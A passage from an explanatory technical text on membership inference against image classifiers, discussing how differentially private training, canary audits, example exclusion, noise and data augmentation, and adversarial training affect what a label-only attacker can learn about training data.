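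These two defenses were also the only ones that protected outliers, the 2% of images least similar to the rest. The best compromise was to start from a network already trained on other images and then train it privately. This kept most of the accuracy, because the network had learned useful features from data that did not need protection.

It is also hard to get both high accuracy and a strong privacy guarantee with larger training sets. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 60% at an ε of about 1, compared with more than 99% without private training. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8.

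Researchers audit how much a model actually leaks by planting a "canary", often an image with a deliberately wrong label, and checking whether they can tell models trained with it from models trained without it. According to Modi and colleagues, the leak measured in audits has come within 30% of the theoretical ε under several assumptions about the attacker. Ordinary members usually leak much less than a canary, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Canaries with wrong labels are also easy targets for a label-only attacker, since a model that never trained on one would rarely return its wrong label.

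Modi and colleagues reduce the audited leak by periodically excluding some examples from further training, such as those with the largest gradients or the least confidence in the true label. They prove that this does not weaken the formal guarantee. In their main audits, the measured lower bound on ε fell to about zero with hardly any loss of accuracy. The excluded examples resemble the hard ones that attacks expose most easily, so leaving them out removes much of what an attacker could find. It could also hurt people with unusual records, and the researchers found this effect mild only if minority groups were large enough or the owner excluded few examples.

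### Training on noisy or altered examples

An owner may add noise to the training examples to make the classifier more robust. This can increase or reduce the leak, depending on whether the noise stays the same throughout training.

If the owner of the class-mean classifier adds noise once to each of the 1,000 examples and then discards the originals, the classifier leaks less about membership. When the added noise has the same standard deviation as the noise already in the data, the accuracy of the best distance threshold falls from 72% to 69%, and the classifier's test accuracy falls from 93% to 90%. With twice that standard deviation, the two accuracies are 64% and 82%. Like private training, the added noise lengthens the weight vector but leaves a member's average overlap with its own contribution to that vector unchanged.

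More commonly, the owner draws fresh noise every time an example is used in training. Over 50 passes, the average of the noisy versions is almost the original example, so the class-mean classifier leaks as much as before. A network might leak more, because it can learn to give the correct label to the whole region where a member's noisy copies lie. An attacker who submits noisy copies tests for this. If the network does not learn to classify noisy copies of non-members equally well, the difference between members and non-members grows.

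Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments with other alterations support this argument, though they did not train on Gaussian noise. Besides the shifted images described earlier, they trained a 28-layer network with an established recipe that reaches 96% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 task. The recipe randomly flips and shifts images, blanks out parts of them and penalizes large weights. It raised test accuracy on the subsets of CIFAR-10 they used, but it raised training accuracy more, so the gap attack also became more accurate. An attack that submitted 1,000 copies of each image, randomly altered in the same ways, matched or beat the attack that used all the confidence scores.

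Adversarial training deliberately pushes the boundary away from the training examples in the directions where it is closest. Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite Song, Shokri and Mittal's *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) as evidence that this can make models more vulnerable to membership inference. The attacks in that work used confidence scores, so the finding is not a direct measure of what a label-only attacker would gain. But the likely cause is that the extra distance does not carry over fully to new examples, which would also strengthen the signal that a distance attack measures.
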